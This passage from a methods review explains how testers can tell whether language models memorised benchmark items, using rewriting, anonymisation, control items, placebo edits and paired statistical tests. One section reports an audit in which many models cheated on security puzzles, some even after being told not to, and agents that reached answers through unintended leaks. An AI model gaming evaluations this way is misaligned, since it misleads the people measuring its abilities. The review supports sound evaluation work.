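To test whether rewriting itself makes tasks harder, the study applied all four levels of rewriting to 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) in both versions. It needed more effort on the rewritten tasks, but the increase was much smaller than on SWE-bench Verified.

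| Change after rewriting, GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | −11.2 points | 0 points |
| Actions | +76% | +8% |
| Input tokens | +255% | +22% |

If confusing names had caused the whole drop on SWE-bench Verified, they should have caused a similar drop on the newer tasks. The difference between the two changes, called a difference-in-differences, is therefore the study's best evidence that familiarity raised the original scores.

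This evidence still comes from one model and 19 successes. A fall of 11 points on the newer tasks would have eliminated about 12 of GPT-5.4-mini's successes, which would have been hard to miss. However, the model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks. Ordinary variation between runs could hide a loss that small.

The extra effort on the newer tasks was greater in old and widely used projects. GPT-5.4-mini could not have memorised the fixes for these tasks, so this extra effort probably comes from losing its general familiarity with those projects. Separating this effect from recall of particular fixes would require comparing old bugs with newer ones from the same projects, as Liang and colleagues did.

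### Small drops on well-known benchmarks

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, found far less sign of memorisation in two benchmarks often suspected of leaking into training data. They tested eight open code models (7 to 33 billion parameters) on 19 benchmarks. They define a model's "memorisation advantage" as the difference between its performance on material seen in training and on similar unseen material. Without full records of the training data, they estimated this from how much rewriting the input changed the models' performance.

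For each item, they made a series of versions that differed more and more from the original. They paraphrased written instructions with a language model, and in code they gave random names to a growing number of variables. Each model answered every version three times. If pₖ is the average performance at level k, and level 0 is the original, the score for the item is the largest drop from one level to the next:

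sensitivity = maxₖ (pₖ − pₖ₊₁)

A model that relies on memorised text should fail suddenly once the input no longer matches that text, while a model that relies on a general skill should get worse gradually. Suppose two models both start at 0.90 and end at 0.30 after five levels of rewriting. The first scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.35, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30, and the drop from 0.88 to 0.35 gives it a sensitivity of 0.53. The second loses 0.12 at every level, so its sensitivity is 0.12. Both lose the same amount in total, but the first looks more like it was reciting memorised text.

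Among the code-generation results that Djiré and colleagues single out, StarCoder had the highest sensitivity, about 0.8 on a set of programming problems called APPS. This is encouraging for the method, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But the training data also included CodeContest, another of the 19 benchmarks, and StarCoder's sensitivity there did not stand out in the same way.

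The models reacted surprisingly little to rewritten inputs from Defects4J and CVEFixes. Defects4J contains 854 real bugs from Java projects, and sensitivity on it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. CVEFixes pairs code containing publicly listed security flaws with the patches that fixed them. Every model's sensitivity on it was below 0.1, while most scores on the other security benchmarks were between 0.4 and 0.8. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general patterns of bugs and vulnerabilities instead of memorising these examples.

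They also offer an opposing explanation, in which the most heavily leaked benchmarks could have the lowest sensitivity. If a piece of code appears in the training data many times, perhaps in slightly different copies, a model may learn to recognise it despite small changes. They changed the code only by renaming variables, and they acknowledge that this may have been too weak to disrupt some memories. Renaming variables does not change the structure of a function, for example.

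The score also depends on how well the model does on the original items. A model that gets most of them wrong has little accuracy to lose, so its sensitivity will be low whatever it has memorised. A high score is ambiguous too, because it can reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, as Djiré and colleagues note. A tester should therefore report the accuracy at every level alongside the largest drop.

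The two code studies do not necessarily conflict. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, agents had to search a whole project for a bug, and they used the names of files and classes to decide where to look. In most of Djiré and colleagues' code tasks, the relevant code was already in the prompt, so the model didn't have to search for it and familiar names were much less useful.

### Hiding company names in financial news

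Financial researchers use anonymisation to find out whether a model's forecast comes from the news or from memory of what happened next. They often backtest a trading strategy, which means applying it to old news and calculating what it would have earned. If the model's training data covers the same period, the model may have memorised how a company's shares moved, a problem called look-ahead bias.

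The approach goes back to Glasserman and Lin's *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price, then replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. Because a headline about a new iPhone is obviously about Apple, they also looked up each company's main products and replaced those. In one headline, they replaced both "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the name of the Xbox game *Halo Infinite*, which could still identify the company.

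The simulated strategy bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. The table shows its average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Headlines | Period | Original | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Covered by the training data | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Collected from the web | After the training data | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Thomson Reuters | Covered by the training data | 10.74 | 13.84 |
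| Thomson Reuters | After the training data | 6.07 | 12.23 |

Hiding the company names raised GPT-3.5's returns in the period its training data covered, although only the Thomson Reuters difference for that period was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the returns had depended on memorised content, they should have fallen. Glasserman and Lin attribute the rise to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's reading of the headline.

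One of their examples shows how memorisation might also make an answer worse. GPT-3.5 classified the news that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion as bad for Allergan's shares in the short term. With Allergan's name hidden, it classified the news as good. The shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later. If GPT-3.5 had memorised the collapse, its first answer may have reflected that outcome instead of the short-term effect.

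Anonymisation can also remove information that a careful reader would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 redundancies, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a good one at a profitable technology company that is reorganising. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements look the same.

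To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and estimate the risk that each company's credit rating would fall. The calls and rating changes all came after the model's stated training cut-off, so it is unlikely to have remembered the outcomes. The original transcripts still produced better predictions than the anonymised ones. About 40% of the loss arose because the model chose different passages as evidence, and about 60% because it judged the same passages differently.

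The difference between original and anonymised results therefore combines at least three effects. Removing recall and removing useful context both tend to lower the score, while removing a distraction raises it. These effects can cancel out, so the model may have used recall even if the scores are equal. Repeating the comparison on documents from after the cut-off gives an estimate of the effects of context and distraction without recall.

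### Recognising an anonymised company

All of this assumes the model can no longer tell which company it is reading about. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested that assumption on earnings calls after masking names, numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of calls by each of the seven largest US technology firms they tested. For Apple, it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

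GPT-4o could also identify less famous companies. One masked transcript mentioned production delays, a retail division, design centres and a change in tax law. None of these details would identify the company alone, but from the combination GPT-4o correctly identified the transcript as the furniture company Ethan Allen's call for the first quarter of 2018.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then rewrote the headlines much more drastically. They had a model reduce each one to a sentence about its likely economic effect, and masked that sentence as well. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that a firm might gain revenue by reaching new consumers. GPT-4o still named the right company for 46.3% of the Apple headlines and 27.5% of the Tesla ones, but only 0.6% of the Nvidia ones. The rates for Apple and Tesla were similar on headlines published after the training cut-off, at 39.2% and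 27.4%. GPT-4o could not have memorised those later headlines, so many of its correct identifications probably came from general knowledge or a tendency to name famous companies.

A seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile reports much better results for "entity neutering", the method on which Lopez-Lira and colleagues based their masking. One model masks and paraphrases a text repeatedly until another can no longer name the company. On more than 500,000 news articles, ChatGPT and other models then did no better than chance at identifying the company. When they failed to identify it, a model found the same positive or negative tone in the article before and after neutering more than 90% of the time. The results may be better because short articles contain fewer clues than an earnings call does.

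The abstract treats the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. This is safe only if hiding the name does not also improve the model's judgement, but it seems to have improved it in Glasserman and Lin's study. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a text is not necessarily anonymous just because a model fails to identify its subject. Another prompt might succeed, or the model might recognise the industry or period and draw on memorised information about what happened.

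How a tester measures recognition also matters. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) gives trading agents four versions of the same stock-market data, which hide the company codes, the dates, both or neither. This helps separate memory of a company from memory of a period. When both were hidden, ten attackers tried to re-identify the data and recovered the code and date together at most 1.5% of the time. This measure doesn't count cases where only the company is recognised, though a model might still benefit from that.

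Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, set an easier task. They masked news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector and size group. The four had similar amounts of news, so that a model couldn't do well just by choosing the company most often in the headlines. Guessing from the amount of news alone would have been right 28% of the time. Commercial models scored between 62% and 74%, while Laya, an open model, scored 32%.

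A model may recognise a company without remembering what its shares did. The commercial models' readings of the news were related to overnight price moves but not to moves during the following day. Laya showed the same pattern although it barely recognised the companies, and restoring the names did not improve the predictions of the commercial model that was best at recognising them. Dehkordi and colleagues think this suggests that recognition did not produce the overnight result, but they stress that neither finding is a direct test of memorisation. All the models came out after the period the study covers, and their training data is undisclosed. The researchers have therefore registered a further test on news from 22 October 2026 onwards, which appeared after the models' release.

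## Ruling out other explanations for a change in score

A model's score can fall after an edit even if the model has memorised nothing. The edit may have made the task harder, or the prompt so odd that the model behaves differently. A score can also stay high because an agent found the answer somewhere other than the evidence or its own weights. Extra runs and control items can test each explanation.

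### The edit made the task harder

Almost any edit lowers accuracy somewhat. With *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes small changes to test questions, realistic typing errors lowered accuracy on 1,172 questions from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge by an average of 2.30 percentage points, and extra spaces lowered it by 0.34.

Rewording can lower scores much more. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded sentences from WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model decides which of two people or things belongs in a blank. All ten models tested scored 6 to 12 points lower. Web searches had found only about 1.1% of the original items, so memorisation of those items can explain very little of the drop. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the rewording moved the blank to the end of the sentence, which meant comparing the models' probabilities for different words.

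To find out how much an edit costs by itself, a tester can make the same edit to control items and subtract. Suppose the suspect items, which the model may have memorised, and the control items give these results:

| | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect items | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Control items | 78% | 72% | −6 points |

The difference-in-differences is the drop on the suspect items minus the drop on the control items:

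(80 − 60) − (78 − 72) = 14 points

The model cannot have memorised the control items, so their 6-point drop estimates how much the edit lowers the score when no recall is involved. The other 14 of the 20 points would then be due to familiarity, either with the particular items or with their subject in general, as may have happened in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*.

The subtraction assumes that, if the model had memorised neither set, the edit would have lowered its score on both by the same amount. Economists call this "parallel trends". Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) relied on it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure memorisation during training. They recorded how much better a model became at predicting a batch of text after training on it, and subtracted the change over the same period on text the model had not been trained on. They point out that parallel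 trends is a weaker assumption than that both sets come from the same distribution. The suspect items can therefore be easier than the control items before the edit, provided that, without memorisation, the edit would lower both scores by the same amount.

Whether two drops are the same size depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting score. If the control items had fallen from 40% to 34%, the drop would still be 6 points, but the model would have lost 15% of its correct answers instead of about 8%. A 15% loss on the suspect items would be 12 points, leaving only 8 points to attribute to familiarity. The choice of scale matters much less if the two sets start with similar scores.

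An older model can help test the assumption if its training ended before either set existed. It has memorised neither, so the edit should lower its accuracy by about the same amount on both. If it loses 12 points on the suspect items and 6 on the control items, the edit is probably harder on the suspect items, and subtracting the 6-point difference reduces the 14 points to 8. This works only if the older model is accurate enough on the original items for its score to fall.

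A difference-in-differences can also underestimate the benefit of memorisation, because it captures only the part that the edit removes. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows how large the rest can be. Singh created 2,048 new database and Python tasks, each with four possible values and an arbitrary key, and nothing in the task revealed which value went with the key. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite halves of the answers, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. Because both copies attempted the same tasks, the experiment did not need matching control items.

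Seeing the answers raised accuracy by an average of 6.33 points, with a range of 3.22 to 10.66 depending on the model and the kind of task. The average advantage was still 6.28 points after a paraphrase, and 4.05 after a deeper rewrite of the data structures. A difference-in-differences based on the paraphrase would have come to only 0.05 points, although exposure had raised accuracy by more than six. The paraphrased tasks kept the same link between key and value, so a model that had learned the link could still use it. An edit that changes the correct answer avoids this problem, because a model that relies on the memorised answer will then be wrong.

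### The control items are different in kind

Research on *membership inference* shows how easily two sets of items can differ. These methods try to tell whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. Researchers usually test them on a set of "members", which the model probably trained on, and a set of "non-members", which it did not.

In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using visual features of the images, without using the model. It reached an AUC of about 98.6% on the VL-MIA-Flickr-2k benchmark. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing would give 50%. The best published method that did use the model had reached 74.0%. The two sets of images were so different that a high score on this benchmark is not evidence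 of memorisation.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, had already found the same problem in eight other datasets. Dates are the most common clue to membership. In one dataset, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members were pages about events from 2023 onwards, so the years mentioned in a page often showed which group it belonged to.

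Choosing items from just before and just after the cut-off helps, but some differences remain. Research papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to a computer-vision conference. GPT-4 came out in March, and the conference's deadline was the same month. But Das and colleagues' classifier for these two months did only slightly better than guessing. It identified 2.7% of members when set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members.

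A tester can run the same check before using a control set, by training a simple classifier to tell suspect items from control items and testing it on held-out items. An AUC near 50% is reassuring. A high AUC does not necessarily ruin the comparison, because a difference-in-differences only needs the edit to affect both sets equally. The difference between the sets may be harmless if the classifier relies on the years mentioned in the text. It is more worrying if the classifier relies on length, topic or answer format, any of which could change how much an edit lowers the score.

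Control items should match the suspect items on those features, on how much of the text the edit changes, and on the process used to produce them. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, made two kinds of question from the same collection of mathematics and physics papers. First, they blanked out phrases in the abstracts. Three models filled in the blanks 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurately when the papers were published after the models' training cut-offs. Second, they had a language model write multi-step problems based on theorems in the papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 points higher on problems from papers published after their cut-offs.

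Zhang, Dev and colleagues think rewriting the material stopped the models from recognising it. That could explain why scores did not drop on the later problems, but recall cannot explain why they rose, so those problems may have been a little easier. If a tester compared old fill-in-the-blank questions with newly written problems, the difference in score would reflect the type of question as well as its age.

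### The input no longer looks natural

Removing evidence can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data (an "off-distribution" or "out-of-distribution" input). The model may give a different answer because the input is unusual, whether or not its original answer depended on the evidence.

Researchers first studied this problem in work on *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. In 2018 Shi Feng and colleagues deleted the least important words from inputs one at a time, and found that models often kept their prediction, with high confidence, even when the remaining words made no sense to people. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed the wider problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining models on inputs with features missing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues found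 that blacking out parts of an image could bias the results, and that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, allow a more natural way of leaving parts out.

The bias can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model correctly classified as containing a tumour. When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the model changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A tester who saw only the change might conclude that the masked parts contained the evidence of the tumour.

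Sridhar and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs. A similar comparison works for multiple-choice questions. If a model chooses option C for 25% of the original questions but 60% of those with a blanked passage, the blank itself probably biases it towards C.

They also propose a correction that takes little compute: training a small linear layer to adjust the model's output scores while leaving the model itself unchanged. It performed as well as or better than methods that need more compute on medical images, text and tables. However, it requires the model's raw scores, which many closed models do not provide. It is also a poor fit for a removal run, because its training moves the answer on the masked input closer to the answer on the full input, and the run is supposed to measure the difference between the two. Retraining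 the whole model is no better, since the tester wants to know about the model as it is.

Changing the input is usually the more practical remedy. The tester can swap in an ordinary passage about someone else or, in a longer document, replace only the relevant paragraph with one of similar length and style.

A *placebo edit* tests whether the model's score changes because of what the edit says or just because the input was altered. It changes a part of the input that is irrelevant to the answer, and should be about as large as the real edit. If the real edit replaces "Warsaw" with "Lisbon", the placebo could replace "Paris" with "Lyon", which leaves Curie's birthplace unchanged. For a removal run, the tester could delete the sentence about Paris and keep the one about Warsaw.

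In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender. Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, this time comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words. Only 5 of 120 tests were still significant. But even compared with paraphrases, models showed a clear gender bias when they guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

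Placebos matter most on yes/no questions, where any change from the original answer counts as a flip. If a placebo flips 14% of those answers, a 20% flip rate under the counterfactual ablation is only a weak sign that the model used the evidence.

Placebos are also useful for testing added material. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a small model trained on French text, and its first results suggested that adding French–English vocabulary to English test questions raised scores by 5 to 9 points on three tasks. The paper then repeated the test with the answer format held constant. Relevant vocabulary raised the average score by 2.33 points, but random, unrelated vocabulary raised it by 2.60, so the model had gained nothing from the translations.

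### The answer came from a third source

An agent may have sources other than the evidence and its model's weights, such as web searches, files left in its working environment or notes from earlier tasks. If one of these contains the answer, the agent can still give it after the tester removes the evidence, and the result will look as if the model had memorised the answer.

An audit by the security company Dreadnode suggests that cheating can have a large effect on scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and checked the record of every attempt. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%) involved it. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% when counting only passes without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 puzzles, but Opus passed 8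 without cheating and GPT-5.5 passed 15.

A model that cheats on a puzzle might have solved it anyway, so the models may have been able to solve more than 26.1% by themselves. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, the average share of clean passes rose to 36.0%. Each model attempted each puzzle only once under each instruction, so the figures for individual models are rough. Instructions are also not a reliable control, because even with a stricter warning, eight models had at least one pass that involved cheating.

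A clean pass also does not rule out memorised content. The puzzles came from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so their solutions could well have been in the training data of models released in 2026.

Anthropic handled a similar problem on BrowseComp by blocking the source of the leaks and rerunning the affected questions. In a correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that a multi-agent version of the model had answered 11 questions in an unintended way. On the rerun, the model still got 8 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model got 5 right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

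This is a removal run in which the tester removes the third source and leaves the task unchanged. It is more informative than marking every suspect answer wrong, which Anthropic did for some single-agent results to avoid repeating the evaluation. That approach would have marked Opus wrong on 8 questions it could answer without the leaks. The second attempts may still have drawn on memorised content or an undiscovered leak.

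Agents that save notes during one task and retrieve them in later ones need a separate control for this stored memory. A tester can delete the notes, which is not possible with memorised content. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether accumulated notes make agents behave less safely. In one experiment, an agent worked through 1,867 emails from an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its safety violations mounted over time, but so did those of an agent with no stored memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so the rising total did not measure the effect of the notes.

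Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore ran each test request twice, once with the stored notes and once without. They attributed a violation to the notes only if it occurred with the notes, did not occur without them, and contained material traceable to them. The same rule works for correct answers. If an agent answers correctly with its notes and incorrectly without them, and the notes contain the answer, the notes are the likely source of the answer.

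They also made the stored memory read-only during testing, which matters for counterfactual ablation too. An agent that reads the original passage about Curie might save "Warsaw" in its notes. If it then answers "Warsaw" when the passage says "Lisbon", the answer may have come from its notes from the previous run. Restoring the same saved state before every run prevents this.

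## Counting the runs and deciding what they show

A language model usually samples each word from a range of likely ones, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gets an item right 80% of the time, and a tester runs the item once before an edit and once after. Even if the edit has no effect, one result will be right and the other wrong in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the edit mattered, so the tester needs to run every item in both versions, preferably several times, and compare the results item by item.

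### Repeated runs

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, recommends several trials per item. It also warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes random sampling, because of details such as how a provider batches requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can make the average score less precise, because it rounds a 60% chance of a right answer up to 100% and a 40% chance down to zero.

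Miller also shows how much repetition helps. With n items and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = [ V + W / K ] / n

V is the variance between items, because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs per item reduce only the contribution from W. If the items' probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs then cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and the reduction can't exceed two thirds.

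Repeating runs usually helps more when the tester compares results item by item, because much of the variation in item difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to one model tested on two versions of each item, as long as hard items tend to stay hard after the edit.

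Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on the items in the test, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls benchmark accuracy. Estimating its accuracy on similar items, which the paper calls generalised accuracy, requires more items. The paper notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A tester who suspects that a particular benchmark has leaked needs only benchmark accuracy.

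*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that can be used when a single item matters by itself. It samples many outputs before and after a change to the input, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than the model's ordinary variation would explain.

A tester can check the whole procedure by running the unedited items twice and comparing the two sets of results, which should differ only by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this check in a study of how fine-tuning changes models' behaviour. On 180 prompts, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

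### The paired table

In the earlier example, accuracy on the suspect items fell from 80% to 60% after an edit. Suppose there are 100 of these items and the edit changes the correct answer to each. The tester runs each version of an item five times and counts it as right if at least three of the five answers are right.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 55 | 25 | 80 |
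| Wrong before the edit | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 70 items with the same result in both versions do not show which version was harder. The other 30 are called discordant. If the edit made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 30 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 5:

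p = 2 × [ C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,5) ] / 2³⁰ = 2 × 174,437 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0003

C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 30, and the 2 at the front allows for an uneven split in either direction. Chance would produce a split like this about three times in 10,000.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, it gave a false alarm about 2% of the time on average, against a threshold of 5%. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. Here it gives 0.0002, so the conclusion is the same. The choice of test can change the conclusion when the split is less lopsided, as in one of their medical examples, where a split of 16 to 6 gives 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035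 with the mid-p version.

The p-value does not show how large the effect is, so the tester also needs an interval for the 20-point difference. Miller's method gives each item a score d of 1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise:

standard error = √( variance of d / n ) = √( 0.263 / 100 ) ≈ 0.051

The 95% interval is 20 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 to 30 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen it to between 8 and 32 points. Statisticians have criticised this simple interval, and *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes several replacements. One based on Wilson scores gives almost the same result here.

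All of this requires the tester to save an identifier with every result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes of 5,000 items in each condition but did not link them across conditions, so its main comparison had to use the averages of three runs.

### What the model answered instead

The paired table shows that the edit lowered the score, but not why. To find out, the tester has to look at the model's answers on the 25 items it got right before the edit and wrong after. Suppose it gave the original answer on 18 of them and a different answer on the other 7.

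The 18 are the main evidence for recall, while the other 7 could be ordinary mistakes. The model also gained 5 items, and if those gains came from random variation, we would expect about 5 losses from it as well.

A different model could also fall from 80% to 60%, with the same 25 losses and 5 gains, but give the original answer on only 2 of the lost items. Its p-value and interval would be identical, but its drop would look like the result of a harder task. This difference can't be seen in an average drop. For instance, Tighidet and colleagues found drops of up to 15.7% with invented facts, but the models rarely returned to the real-world answers.

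A model can return to the original answer by chance. If the edited item is a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, one of which is the original answer, a model choosing at random among those three would pick the original on about 8 of the 25. The chance of it doing so on 18 or more is about 1 in 11,000. The tester still needs control items to rule out guesses from a general prior.

The rate also depends on which items the tester includes. Longpre and colleagues, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, counted only items that the model had answered correctly before the edit. On that basis the persistence rate is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. Their "memorisation ratio" also leaves out third answers:

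memorisation ratio = original / (original + new) = 18 / (18 + 55) ≈ 25%

Formatting errors can distort these rates. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often models still give the standard answer. Its smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, gave the standard answer most often when the prompt contained 32 worked examples, but it also made the fewest formatting errors then (20.1%, compared with 61.5% with no examples). Part of the rise may have occurred because more of its answers were readable.

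*ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, and found that models gave the original problem's answer more often on older benchmarks such as MATH-500 than on newer ones such as AIME 2025. This is consistent with the models recalling answers, since the older problems have had longer to enter training data. But some of the older benchmarks contain grade-school problems, whose answers are often small numbers, so accidental matches may also be more common there. It is harder to explain as an accident one transcript in which the model correctly worked out −1, decided that a length could not be negative, and then produced a false calculation ending in the original answer, 20.

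### Showing that an edit made no difference

Testers often want to show that an edit had no effect, for example that a model does equally well after a rewrite that keeps the answer the same. A non-significant p-value is not enough to show this. It may mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the test was too small to find one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026).

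Equivalence testing separates these possibilities. The tester sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance.

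Suppose that after a rewrite, a model misses 6 of 100 items it had answered correctly and correctly answers 4 it had missed. The McNemar p-value is 0.75, but the 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a 7-point loss to a 3-point gain. A drop of more than 5 points is still possible, so the high p-value doesn't show that the rewrite had no effect. With 400 items and the same proportions, the interval would run from a 4.6-point loss to a gain of less than 1 point, which would rule out a drop of more than 5 points.

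A margin can also be too wide. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference between the two languages on the McNemar test, but the difference was never more than 4.8 points, so the versions still counted as equivalent. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for comparing languages, but it would be too wide for detecting recall, since seeing the answers in training raised accuracy by an average of only 6.33 points in Singh's experiment.

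### Several edits of one item

Five edits to each of 20 passages do not provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. If a model has memorised a passage about Curie, for example, it may well fail on all five edits to that passage.

In the extreme case, all five edits of a passage have the same result. The 100 items in the paired table then provide only 20 independent results, one per passage, of which the model lost 5 and gained 1. The drop is still 20 points, but the exact McNemar p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.22.

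Real edits are usually only partly correlated, and a clustered test can allow for this. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* gives a version of the McNemar test that Durkalski and colleagues developed for such data. For each passage k, with nₖ edits, bₖ is the number of items lost and cₖ the number gained:

χ² = ( Σₖ (bₖ − cₖ) / nₖ )² / Σₖ ( (bₖ − cₖ) / nₖ )²

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the extreme case, the formula gives 4² / 6, or 2.7, which is below that threshold. Treating the 100 items as independent gives 20² / 30, or 13.3, which is above it.

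Miller found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. Test items can also share something broader than a passage, as when several bug reports come from the same software project. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of outdated facts in agents' memory, uses a single history for all its questions, and warns that its McNemar p-values therefore apply only to that benchmark, not to other histories.

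### Checking an automatic judge

When answers are free text, testers often use another language model to grade them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for the judge's errors. It uses the judge's sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all the answers, the corrected accuracy is:

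accuracy = ( p + q₀ − 1 ) / ( q₀ + q₁ − 1 )

Edits that change the correct answer can also mislead the judge, which may have memorised the original answers. Suppose the judge rejects a quarter of the correct answers to the edited items but makes no other errors. A model that is right 80% of the time on both versions would then appear to drop to 60% on the edited one. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity recovers the true figure (0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80), but only if the tester measured that sensitivity on the edited items.

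Fiedler (2026) found a similar problem when a judge compares two models (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). One judge of biology answers scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect (q₀ + q₁ − 1). When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models in biology, one comparison confidently ranked the better model below the worse one. A tester should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each version of the items. Lee and colleagues estimate that, with a mediocre judge, narrowing the interval to 10 points can take about 200 labelled answers.

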